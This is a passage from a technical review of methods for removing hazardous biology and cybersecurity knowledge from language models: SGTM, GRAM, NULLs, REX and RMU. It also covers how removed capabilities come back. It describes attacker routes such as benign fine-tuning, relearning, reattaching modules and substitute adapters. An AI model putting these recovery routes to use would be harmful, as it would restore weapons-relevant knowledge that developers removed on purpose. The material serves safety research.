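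The evidence that absorption causes this is incomplete. When Shilov and colleagues switched off the masks and looked at which parameters each text would update, Spanish mostly affected the reserved ones, but the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

The other test of SGTM was harder, because biology is harder to separate from medicine than Spanish is from English. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, but many articles labelled medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the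 environment. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than the models trained on filtered data, as intended. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the model trained with the strict filter and worse than the one trained with the weak filter. SGTM needed about 5% more computing power than unfiltered training to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as the unfiltered model. The model unlearned with the method from the WMDP paper needed only 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and both SGTM and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set. SGTM started from a slightly worse general model, which may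 have slowed its relearning. When they corrected for this by comparing it with filtered models stopped earlier in training, its later progress matched that of the weakly filtered model. SGTM therefore seems to resist relearning about as well as filtering does, and probably no better.

### GRAM: a large core and small modules

SGTM produces a model with one removable subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends this to several. It trains models with modules, which are blocks of neurons that can be switched on or off. Each layer adds the outputs of any active modules to the core network's output. In the 800-million-parameter models that Roland and colleagues trained, the core had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each module had 640.

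The training program processes texts in batches, each with one label. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both contribute to the predictions. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with a probability called the auxiliary spread, p(as). On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With a probability called core robustness, p(cr), the program also switches on one random module, which learns from the general text as well. This trains the core to work both with and without modules. The auxiliary factor controls how often the program draws batches from each sensitive collection. Roland and colleagues drew virology batches three times as often as the collection's size alone would imply.

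In the 800-million-parameter models, p(as) was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches trained the core directly. A developer who uses GRAM this way can't promise that the remaining parameters never learned from the deleted data, which FlexOlmo's builders can. The case for GRAM therefore depends on measurements of what the model can do after the module is removed.

### Measuring removal with the compute ratio

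Roland and colleagues report most of their results as compute ratios. They train a baseline model of ordinary design on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. To score another model, they find the point at which the baseline had the same loss and divide by the length of the baseline's full run:

compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss) / (baseline steps in the full run)

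They fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), to the baseline's losses to find the number of training steps s that corresponds to any loss. Suppose the curve for virology is L(s) = 10 × s^(−0.1) and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its loss is 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. If a model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 4.27, its compute ratio is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5.

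At a ratio of 0.5, the model's probability for the correct token in this example is typically only about 25% lower than the baseline's, because loss falls slowly late in training. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that half of the knowledge is gone. It also can't be expected to reach zero, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict its grammar and everyday words. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a model trained on filtered data.

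Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in small models trained on children's stories, with separate modules for certain topics. When p(as) was 0, so that text on those topics never trained the core, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for retained ones. When p(as) was 1, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04. Letting the core learn from sensitive text therefore improves the complete model but makes removal less effective. When p(cr) was 0, general performance was 0.98 with all the modules off but 0.87 with one on, since the modules had never been active on general text. When p(cr) was 1, general performance fell to 0.79 with the modules off, because the core depended on them. Intermediate values gave about 0.93 with the modules off or with one on.

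### What GRAM removes

The main story experiment trained models with 26 million parameters on 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five separate models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with one topic each. They also tested DEMix, LoRA adapters on a filtered core, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the scores after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

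| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scores within about 0.02 of filtering in every column and needs one training run instead of five. DEMix has the lowest score on removed topics only because it performs poorly on every topic. Removed topics still score fairly high under filtering and GRAM because children's stories have so much in common. In one sample, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

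The 800-million-parameter models are a more realistic test. Their core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, each had about 40 million tokens and their own module. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. When Roland and colleagues looked at single sentences, they found that deleting a module mostly worsened predictions of specialist words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and hardly affected predictions of the words around them.

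The labels applied to whole collections, not individual documents. The virology module was trained on research papers from a biomedical archive, while any web page that explained how viruses spread went to the core. The filtered models were also trained on those web pages, so a model that matches them after its module is deleted has lost roughly what the research papers added but keeps what it learned about viruses from the web.

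To check whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3% of the text available on it. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering held up well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with little data, and they expect that a larger effort would recover part of the capability even from filtered models.

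Loss was the only measure in these experiments. It usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks, but a model that is poor at predicting virology papers could still help with one dangerous step. Similarly, the loss on general text is averaged over web pages, code and papers of every kind, so damage to subjects entangled with virology, such as cell biology, could go unnoticed.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

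Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the core data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM stayed close to filtering on the removed subjects, and the compute ratio for those subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues think small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can also learn from the core data, while larger models learn more that only the specialist text can provide.

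Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but the attacker had 0.5 million tokens at every size. That was about a fifth of the training text on a subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest, so some of the improvement comes from a weaker attack.

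The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the retained subject, also jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in their training code. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules and diluted what they learned from specialist text. Fixing this in a 200-million-parameter model raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed score at about 0.7. The jump is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale, but it shows that small details of the training code can have a large effect on scores.

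### When half the labels are missing

Nobody can label a web-sized training set perfectly, so GRAM's result with missing labels may matter more than its close match to filtering. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. On the unlabelled half, GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules together. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text and trained the core on it.

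With all the modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below their 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption, in which a module that has already learned virology from labelled papers should also learn most of the virology in unlabelled ones. They have not tested this explanation directly. To get good results, they had to shrink each module from 10% of the baseline's feed-forward network to 1.25%, so a developer may need to know roughly how good the labels are before choosing the design.

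The labels were also missing from a random half of the data. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in an unfamiliar vocabulary or dangerous methods inside an otherwise harmless paper. If the labelled examples teach the module nothing close to the missed material, absorption will probably be much weaker.

### When an adapter is enough

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison at 800 million parameters, and its results stayed close to those of filtering across the seven model sizes. Roland and colleagues first trained a core without the four sensitive collections, froze it, and then trained one adapter per subject. Deleting an adapter leaves exactly the filtered core. If the labels are reliable, this is a stronger guarantee than GRAM's, because no labelled virology paper ever changed the core.

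In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues reported that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but in the fuller version the two were comparable in the main setting. The shape of the modules doesn't seem to matter much. In 100-million-parameter models, GRAM worked about as well with LoRA-style modules as with blocks of neurons, so the two methods differ in how they train the modules.

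LoRA did worse than GRAM when several modules were on at once. GRAM's virology score was about the same with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, even though training had never switched on all four together. Adding four LoRA adapters together lowered performance on every subject. GRAM would therefore be the better choice for a biosecurity laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity. Because its four modules combine well, one training run gives 16 possible profiles. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why GRAM's modules combine better. They also caution that their experiments favoured LoRA, because each adapter was trained on little text, in a single pass.

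### NULLs: a removable part for every document

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which is practical for four subjects or even 20 but not for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made about 6 million Wikipedia articles individually removable by assigning them overlapping sets of neurons. In each layer, their model (called a NULL) has 500 backbone neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 sinks, and only those sinks are on when the model trains on that article. Any two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer.

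Unlike SGTM and GRAM, NULLs block no gradients, so each article updates the backbone as well as its own sinks. The separation comes from interference between articles. If only one article mentions a fact, updates from every other article can disrupt the backbone's memory of it, whereas each of the article's sinks is active for only 1.25% of the others. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little training pressure on the backbone to store it. If many articles mention the fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone.

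Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters, using fill-in-the-blank questions and a measure called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct answer) / average P(plausible wrong answers)

Both probabilities are adjusted for answer length, and a truth ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. To remove an article, the researchers switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar other article instead. The truth ratio mostly collapsed towards zero for facts that appeared in only one article, while facts in several articles were largely unaffected. Some of the single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could answer those too, apparently by inferring them from related knowledge. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

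As with FlexOlmo, a design that suits a publisher would not work for removing virology. Important facts about viruses appear in many papers, so if each paper had its own sinks, those facts would end up in the backbone. The developer would have to give all the virology papers one shared set of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, which they treated as one source among 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model resembled one that had never trained on the books, and it relearned them at about the same speed as that model would learn them. Fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps.

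Switching off sinks leaves them in the model's files. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could set them to zero permanently, but each sink also serves about 75,000 other articles. Permanently removing one article would zero 1.25% of the sinks, so about half would be gone after 55 removals. Removing articles one at a time is therefore much more practical for a hosted model than for one with open weights.

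### What post-training might undo

The SGTM, GRAM and NULLs experiments did not include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs) that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. It could plausibly weaken the separation, because fine-tuning the whole model on sample answers that include advanced biology may teach the core some of what pretraining had kept in the virology module.

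One way to avoid this is to keep routing gradients during post-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) does this with adapters on frozen pretrained models, which have 8 billion parameters in the reinforcement learning experiments and 32 billion in the supervised fine-tuning experiments. The reinforcement learning labels come from monitors with systematic blind spots, which is closer to real labelling errors than GRAM's random half. But the method targets unwanted behaviour learned during post-training, so the results don't show whether a core that pretraining kept free of virology would stay that way.

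## Can knowledge already spread through a model be moved into removable parts?

SGTM and GRAM separate knowledge while a model is first learning it, so they can't help a developer whose model is already trained. REX (relocating into removable experts), which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, starts from a finished MoE model. It adds new experts to every layer to collect the hazardous knowledge, then deletes them before release. This partly works. In one of the three models tested, deletion removed roughly a third of the hazardous biology knowledge measured by WMDP. A conventional unlearning step then hid most of the rest, but ordinary fine-tuning brought much of it back.

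### How REX moves knowledge

The main example in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* is Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Each of its 40 layers has a shared expert and 256 ordinary experts, and the router picks eight of the ordinary experts for each token. The researchers ran REX separately for biology and for cybersecurity. They used the documents that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning as hazardous text, and text from educational web pages as general text.

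They first count how often the router picks each expert on the two kinds of text, and subtract:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

An expert that the router picks for 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general tokens has a Δ of 9 points. An expert picked for 30% and 29% has a Δ of only 1 point, and a copy of it would hold little that is specific to biology, because the router picks it about equally often for both kinds of token. In each layer, the researchers copy the eight experts with the largest Δ, along with their rows in the router. They also scale down the originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, because at full strength the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. Setting the originals to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

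This step assumes that hazardous text relies on some experts much more than general text does. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed that the text to be forgotten often activates a small subset of experts disproportionately, while ordinary text may use them much less.

The researchers then train the enlarged model on 164 million tokens of hazardous biology text and 109 million tokens of general text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. The attention layers and shared experts stay frozen. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and general text only the original ones, but both can update the router. The router also can't pick the new experts on general text, so the original experts learn to handle it alone. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then fade, because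 networks tend to forget what they no longer train on. It probably doesn't fade completely, since educational web pages contain a fair amount of biology.

So far this resembles SGTM. REX also adds two penalties that steer the router:

L = L(text) + L(mass) + λ L(rank)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The mass penalty applies when the new experts receive less than 75% of the router's weight on hazardous text, or more than 2% on general text. The rank penalty applies only to general text and is

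L(rank) = max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

where s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the new ones. If s is 1 and h is 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. It falls to zero once the best new expert is at least 0.1 below the cutoff. The block on the new experts exists only during this training, so afterwards their low scores have to keep general tokens away from them.

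The steering worked fairly well for biology. Across the three models, the new experts' share of the weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, their share reached only 35–47% after training on about 7 million hazardous tokens.

"Relocating" is a slightly generous word for what REX did in Qwen3.5. It copied the knowledge into new experts, weakened the originals and trained the router to prefer the copies. The researchers added a little random noise when they made the copies, then set the copies' learning rate to zero, so they didn't change during training. In the other two models, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, the copies did learn from the biology text.

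### What deletion removes

The scores below are for WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gets 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| New experts reattached after cleanup | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |

Deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score from 81.8% to 62.9%, which leaves about two thirds of the original model's margin over guessing. The original experts, shared experts and attention layers can therefore answer many of the questions without the new experts. In Gemma 4, deletion lowered the score by only 6 points.

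Deleting any eight experts per layer might have hurt the model, so the researchers ran a control on Intern-S2. They kept the new experts and deleted eight random original experts from every layer, repeating this with five random selections. The biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before any deletion and 64.3% with the new experts deleted. The MMLU score was about 82% either way. The drop in biology therefore depends on which experts are deleted.

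This control can't show how much each part of the training contributes. With the full method, deletion left Intern-S2 at 64.3%. It left the model at 68.4% when the researchers used only the rule about which text updates which experts, 70.2% when they left out the router penalties, and 65.9% when they left out the block on general text. These are single runs and the gaps are small, but they suggest that most of the effect comes from copying the experts, weakening the originals and restricting the updates.

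*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that some entanglement is unavoidable. A network represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the paper argues that no subset of parameters can therefore isolate one capability without also affecting general ones. REX's results are consistent with this, but the argument doesn't establish how large the overlap has to be. REX also retrains the model before cutting anything out, so more training might leave less behind.

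### What RMU does to the rest

To deal with the remaining knowledge, the researchers use RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method from the WMDP paper. At one chosen layer, the sum of its forget and retain terms is

L = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(general) − h₀(general)‖²

averaged over tokens. Here h is the vector that the layer produces for a token, and h₀ is the vector it produced before the cleanup. The vector u is a random direction that stays the same throughout, c is a large number (300 for Qwen3.5), and α again balances the two terms. The forget term pulls the vectors for all hazardous tokens towards the same large and meaningless vector, which the later layers can't use.

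In the original experiments, Li and colleagues lowered Mixtral's biology score from 74.8% to 34.0%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the internal vectors of models unlearned with RMU. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge.

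Later work suggests that much of RMU's effect comes from hiding knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) found that RMU mostly works by flooding the model's internal vectors with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. When the junk was cleared, the model regained about 71% of its lost biology score and 45% of its lost cybersecurity score. It did not regain the rest, so RMU also does some deeper damage. The junk can also appear on harmless questions. In *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single word from the forgotten topic was enough to make a model misbehave on such a question.

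For Qwen3.5, the RMU cleanup lowered the biology score from 62.9% to 32.4%. This is 60% of the total drop from the original 83.2%, so more of REX's effect at this stage comes from unlearning than from deletion. The cleanup changed only experts in layers 7 to 9, so knowledge in the other layers' parameters probably remains. The same cleanup on the original model, with no relocation or deletion, lowered the score to 41.6%. Moving and deleting the experts therefore lowered the score by about 9 points more than cleanup alone, before any further training.

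The researchers froze the routers during this step, which blocks the most direct way for training to produce what Zhuang and colleagues called fake unlearning, in which the router sends hazardous text to other experts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, explain that the router is easier for training to change than the experts, since one small matrix controls access to every expert in the layer. They restrict how the router can change, which reduced knowledge recovery from 11% to 3% when someone with access to the weights forced the original experts to run.

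### Did REX move the knowledge or destroy it?

When the researchers reattached the deleted experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 and changed nothing else, its biology score went from 32.4% back to 80.8%. A developer who keeps the experts can therefore restore the capability that REX removed.

The researchers conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the new experts. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the model scored 62.9% without those experts before the cleanup. Once they are back, the router sends most hazardous tokens through them in every layer, including the three that RMU altered. Much of the junk may then never enter the calculation, leaving the later layers able to use knowledge they already contained. If so, the 48-point rise comes partly from knowledge in the new experts and partly from knowledge elsewhere that has become usable again.

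Intern-S2 gives some support for this. It scored 79.4% with the new experts before the cleanup but only 61.9% when the researchers put the same experts back afterwards, so RMU was still disrupting it. The researchers later fine-tuned the complete model on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, and its score rose to 78.6%, so the missing knowledge was evidently still in the model.

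### The cost in biology and medicine

The paper's abstract reports that Qwen3.5 loses less than 3 points on MMLU. That figure is the difference, after cleanup, between the model with the new experts (80.1%) and without them (77.2%). The original model scored 82.4%, so the reduced model is 5.2 points below it. About 2.0 of these points were lost to the relocation training, 1.8 to deletion and 1.4 to RMU. Approved users also get a weaker model, since the full model scores 2.3 points below the original.

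The loss is very uneven. Qwen3.5's average fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, and from 81.7% to 79.0% on the other subjects. The ten subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% of the loss. The 20-point drop is the relevant figure for someone who uses the public model to study medicine.

RMU, the cleanup step, did much less damage to these subjects on its own. On Intern-S2, it left them at 85.8%, whereas the full procedure left them at 68.2%. The researchers argue that RMU alone suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, while deletion removes both. If so, part of the loss reflects knowledge that deletion actually removed. It also means that the removable module REX produces is closer to a biology module than a bioweapons module, which is perhaps to be expected when the hazardous text consists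 of biology papers.

Removing cybersecurity knowledge did less damage to Qwen3.5, lowering its MMLU score by 1.7 points. But removing it from Gemma 4 lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning recovered most of that loss.

### What happens after fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned every version on the same 250 million tokens of general instructions. They did this to REX in two ways. In the intended procedure, the developer reattaches the new experts, fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts again before release. In the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the reduced model directly, with the experts already gone. The biology scores afterwards were:

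| What the researchers fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REX model, with the new experts deleted afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Reduced REX model | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Model unlearned with RMU alone | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| Original model | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |

With the intended procedure, Qwen3.5's score rises from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the model unlearned with RMU alone rises from 44.1% to 78.3% and loses nearly all of its protection. REX does less well on Intern-S2, where the score rises from 29.6% to 55.0%. Even so, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning of all the usable methods, for both subjects in all three models. The researchers compared it with nine unlearning methods, leaving out those that had severely damaged the model's general ability.

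The 42.8% result depends on the developer having the new experts during fine-tuning. A person who downloads the public model doesn't have them and can only fine-tune what is there. The closest test of that situation gave 63.0%, which is 20 points worse. The test doesn't match the situation exactly, because the downloaded model would already have been through the developer's fine-tuning, and the researchers did not fine-tune that version a second time.

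The 63.0% is also almost exactly what Qwen3.5 scored after deletion alone (62.9%). Intern-S2 likewise scored about the same after fine-tuning (64.6%) as after deletion alone (64.3%). The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the RMU cleanup and left the effect of deletion in place. But Gemma 4 reached only 55.7%, well below the 70.2% it had scored after deletion alone, so part of its cleanup survived. In cybersecurity, all three models stayed below their deletion-only scores.

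Freezing the routers can't explain the difference, because the original Qwen3.5's score still rose from 41.6% to 78.8% when the researchers fine-tuned it with frozen routers after the same cleanup. Starting from the reduced REX model instead gives a score about 16 points lower, which is the best available estimate of deletion's remaining effect once someone else has fine-tuned the model.

According to the researchers, keeping the new experts attached helps so much because the router sends them text related to biology, so whatever the model learns from that text is removed along with them. But the researchers had removed the life-science material from the instructions, so there can't have been much of that text. The new experts may instead reduce how much fine-tuning repairs the rest of the model. If they already let the model handle anything resembling biology, the junk from RMU causes few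 errors, and fine-tuning does little to remove it. This would resemble absorption in gradient routing. It would also fit the large rebound in Intern-S2, where the reattached experts made up for much less of RMU's damage. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### No test with hazardous data

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests fine-tuning the reduced model on hazardous text. This is a serious gap because an attacker would have no reason to leave biology out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues (SGTM) and Roland and colleagues (GRAM) both retrained their models on the removed subjects, so their results are better evidence about a deliberate attack, although their models were much smaller. If fine-tuning on general instructions can bring REX's reduced Qwen3.5 to 63.0%, fine-tuning on virology papers would probably bring it at least that high with fewer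 tokens.

Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much useful knowledge returns. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised an RMU model's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%. But when the author restored scores by another method and read what two of the models wrote, only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The low scores are also hard to interpret. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so a model that scores 42.8% need not know any virology. A score of 63.0% is harder to explain this way.

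### REX inside a larger model

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since built REX into its own model with 35 billion parameters. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system that goes through repeated rounds of safety training, in which automated attacks test for weaknesses and further training repairs them. Unlearned knowledge could come back in any round, so the developers train the full model each time but run the attacks and checks on the version without the removable experts, because that is the version the public would get.

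They also use one set of removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity, adding 16 experts to the 256 in each layer. They report that deleting these experts substantially lowers both WMDP scores and that the removal lasts through post-training and the rounds of safety training, while RMU's effect almost completely disappears under the same post-training. Sharing the experts makes the model simpler to manage but gives it only two capability profiles, so a security firm that needs the cybersecurity knowledge would also have to take the hazardous biology.

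## How easily does a removed capability come back after release?

Suppose a developer removes virology knowledge from a model before releasing it, and a user wants that knowledge back. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little further training may revive it, as fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did for much of the biology that REX had hidden. If it isn't, the user can train the model on virology papers. The user can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model the papers or a search tool when using it. If the developer deleted a module, the user can look for a copy to reattach or train a small adapter to replace it.

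These routes work against different forms of removal. Revival works against unlearning, and against deleting a module if the core still holds the knowledge, but not on a model that never learned the subject. Fresh teaching works against every form of removal with enough training. Supplying documents gets around data filtering and deletion because the model can still use text it is given, but it may fail against kinds of unlearning that also disrupt how the model handles text on the subject. Reattachment requires a copy of the module. A substitute adapter is a small file that stores the result of revival or fresh teaching.

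### Old knowledge or new learning?

An unlearned model that answers virology questions after being fine-tuned on virology may have recovered old knowledge or simply learned from the new text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining text doesn't contain the test answers, so a model that gets them right must have kept them in its weights. Retraining can bring them back because unlearning tends to suppress a whole group of facts together, and retraining on some of them reverses the suppression of the rest.

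Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer to a question about the fact, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. If the World Health Organization had begun work in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should be no different. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the accuracy on the test facts serves as an estimate. High accuracy shows that the information is still there, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it has gone.

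They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each run they retrained on 628 questions, tested on 157 others, and calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had left general accuracy largely intact. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would recover to at least 70%. A model that had lost the facts entirely would score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%.

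As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people scored at most 31.2% on the fifth of the facts held out for testing after retraining on the rest, so retraining alone revealed very little about the held-out facts. But when they first taught the model the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods resisted retraining well, with recovery rates below 35%. Facts that a model learned late therefore seem easier to remove, and experiments that add facts to a finished model, as LACUNA did, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

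The test could miss facts that remain in the model if each is hidden in a different place, because training the model on some of them might not recover the others. The test also doesn't apply to skills such as writing code, which can't be divided into independent facts. Much of what a virologist can do depends on skills of this kind.

### Harmless text can be enough

An attacker may be able to restore a removed capability without any hazardous text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on a general collection of web pages. The unlearning method RMU had lowered one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 71.0% to 10.8%, which is below chance because the model often gave no valid answer. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the web pages, the score was 72.0%. When they used biology articles from Wikipedia instead, 100 steps were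 usually enough to restore the capability. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the unlearning methods had taught the models to filter out harmful questions but had left the information in place.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another early result, in which other researchers raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4% with just five samples of the kind of text the model was supposed to retain. The original model had scored 64.4%.

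Researchers disagree about which harmless text restores removed knowledge when a model is trained on it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the forgotten subject restored the knowledge fully, but unrelated samples did not. Training on one hazardous subject also restored knowledge of the other. For example, biology text brought back cybersecurity knowledge. On the benchmark *BLUR* (2025), models likewise recovered more when the training text was closer in topic to the removed knowledge.

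Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The text collections on closer topics were larger, so models trained on them for one full pass received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of updates and took the best result during training, most of the difference disappeared. In a Harry Potter trivia test, meaningless Latin filler text was about as effective at restoring the removed knowledge as passages about Harry Potter.

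They then tested whether fine-tuning restores more unlearned information when the text shares its topic or its sentence structure. They took a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tried to restore those ten names. Fine-tuning on other facts about the same ten authors did little. Fine-tuning on questions about different authors' names, phrased like the forgotten questions, worked much better. Under one unlearning method, it restored names within a few updates, while the other text restored none. The unlearning had apparently suppressed a pattern of question and answer more than the facts. When the researchers rephrased the unwanted questions in many different ways before unlearning, fine-tuning restored much less. However, the model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning about late-learned facts applies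 here too.

The practical problem for a developer who relies on unlearning is that others may restore the removed capability by accident. A company that fine-tunes the public model on customer service transcripts may bring back its knowledge of hazardous biology without realizing it or testing for it.

### Can unlearning be made to last?

Two groups have explained the fragility in similar terms and used the explanation to build more durable methods. When a model reads text about biology, its internal vectors vary a lot along a few directions, which represent common features of such text, and only a little along many others, which represent more specific content. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the vectors along the high-variance directions. Further training on similar text reverses those shifts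 quickly. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the shift that T steps undo along a given direction is about

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has undone 90% of the shift along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone only about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the high-variance directions from the calculation before unlearning, so the changes fall mostly on the other directions. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's biology questions. RMU alone lowered the score from 64.0% to 26.7%, but retraining raised it to 49.8%. Their best combination of methods lowered the score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it to only 26.4%. The general MMLU score stayed within a point of the original with this combination.

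Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, filter the weight updates themselves in a similar way. Within the main directions they analysed, 34% of a simulated attacker's update fell in the 50 directions with the most variance. The figure was 33–41% for older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect, so the older methods make their changes where an attacker's training will overwrite them. After fine-tuning attacks on three models, one of them an MoE, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five older methods. Attackers did no better when they knew how RepSelect worked.

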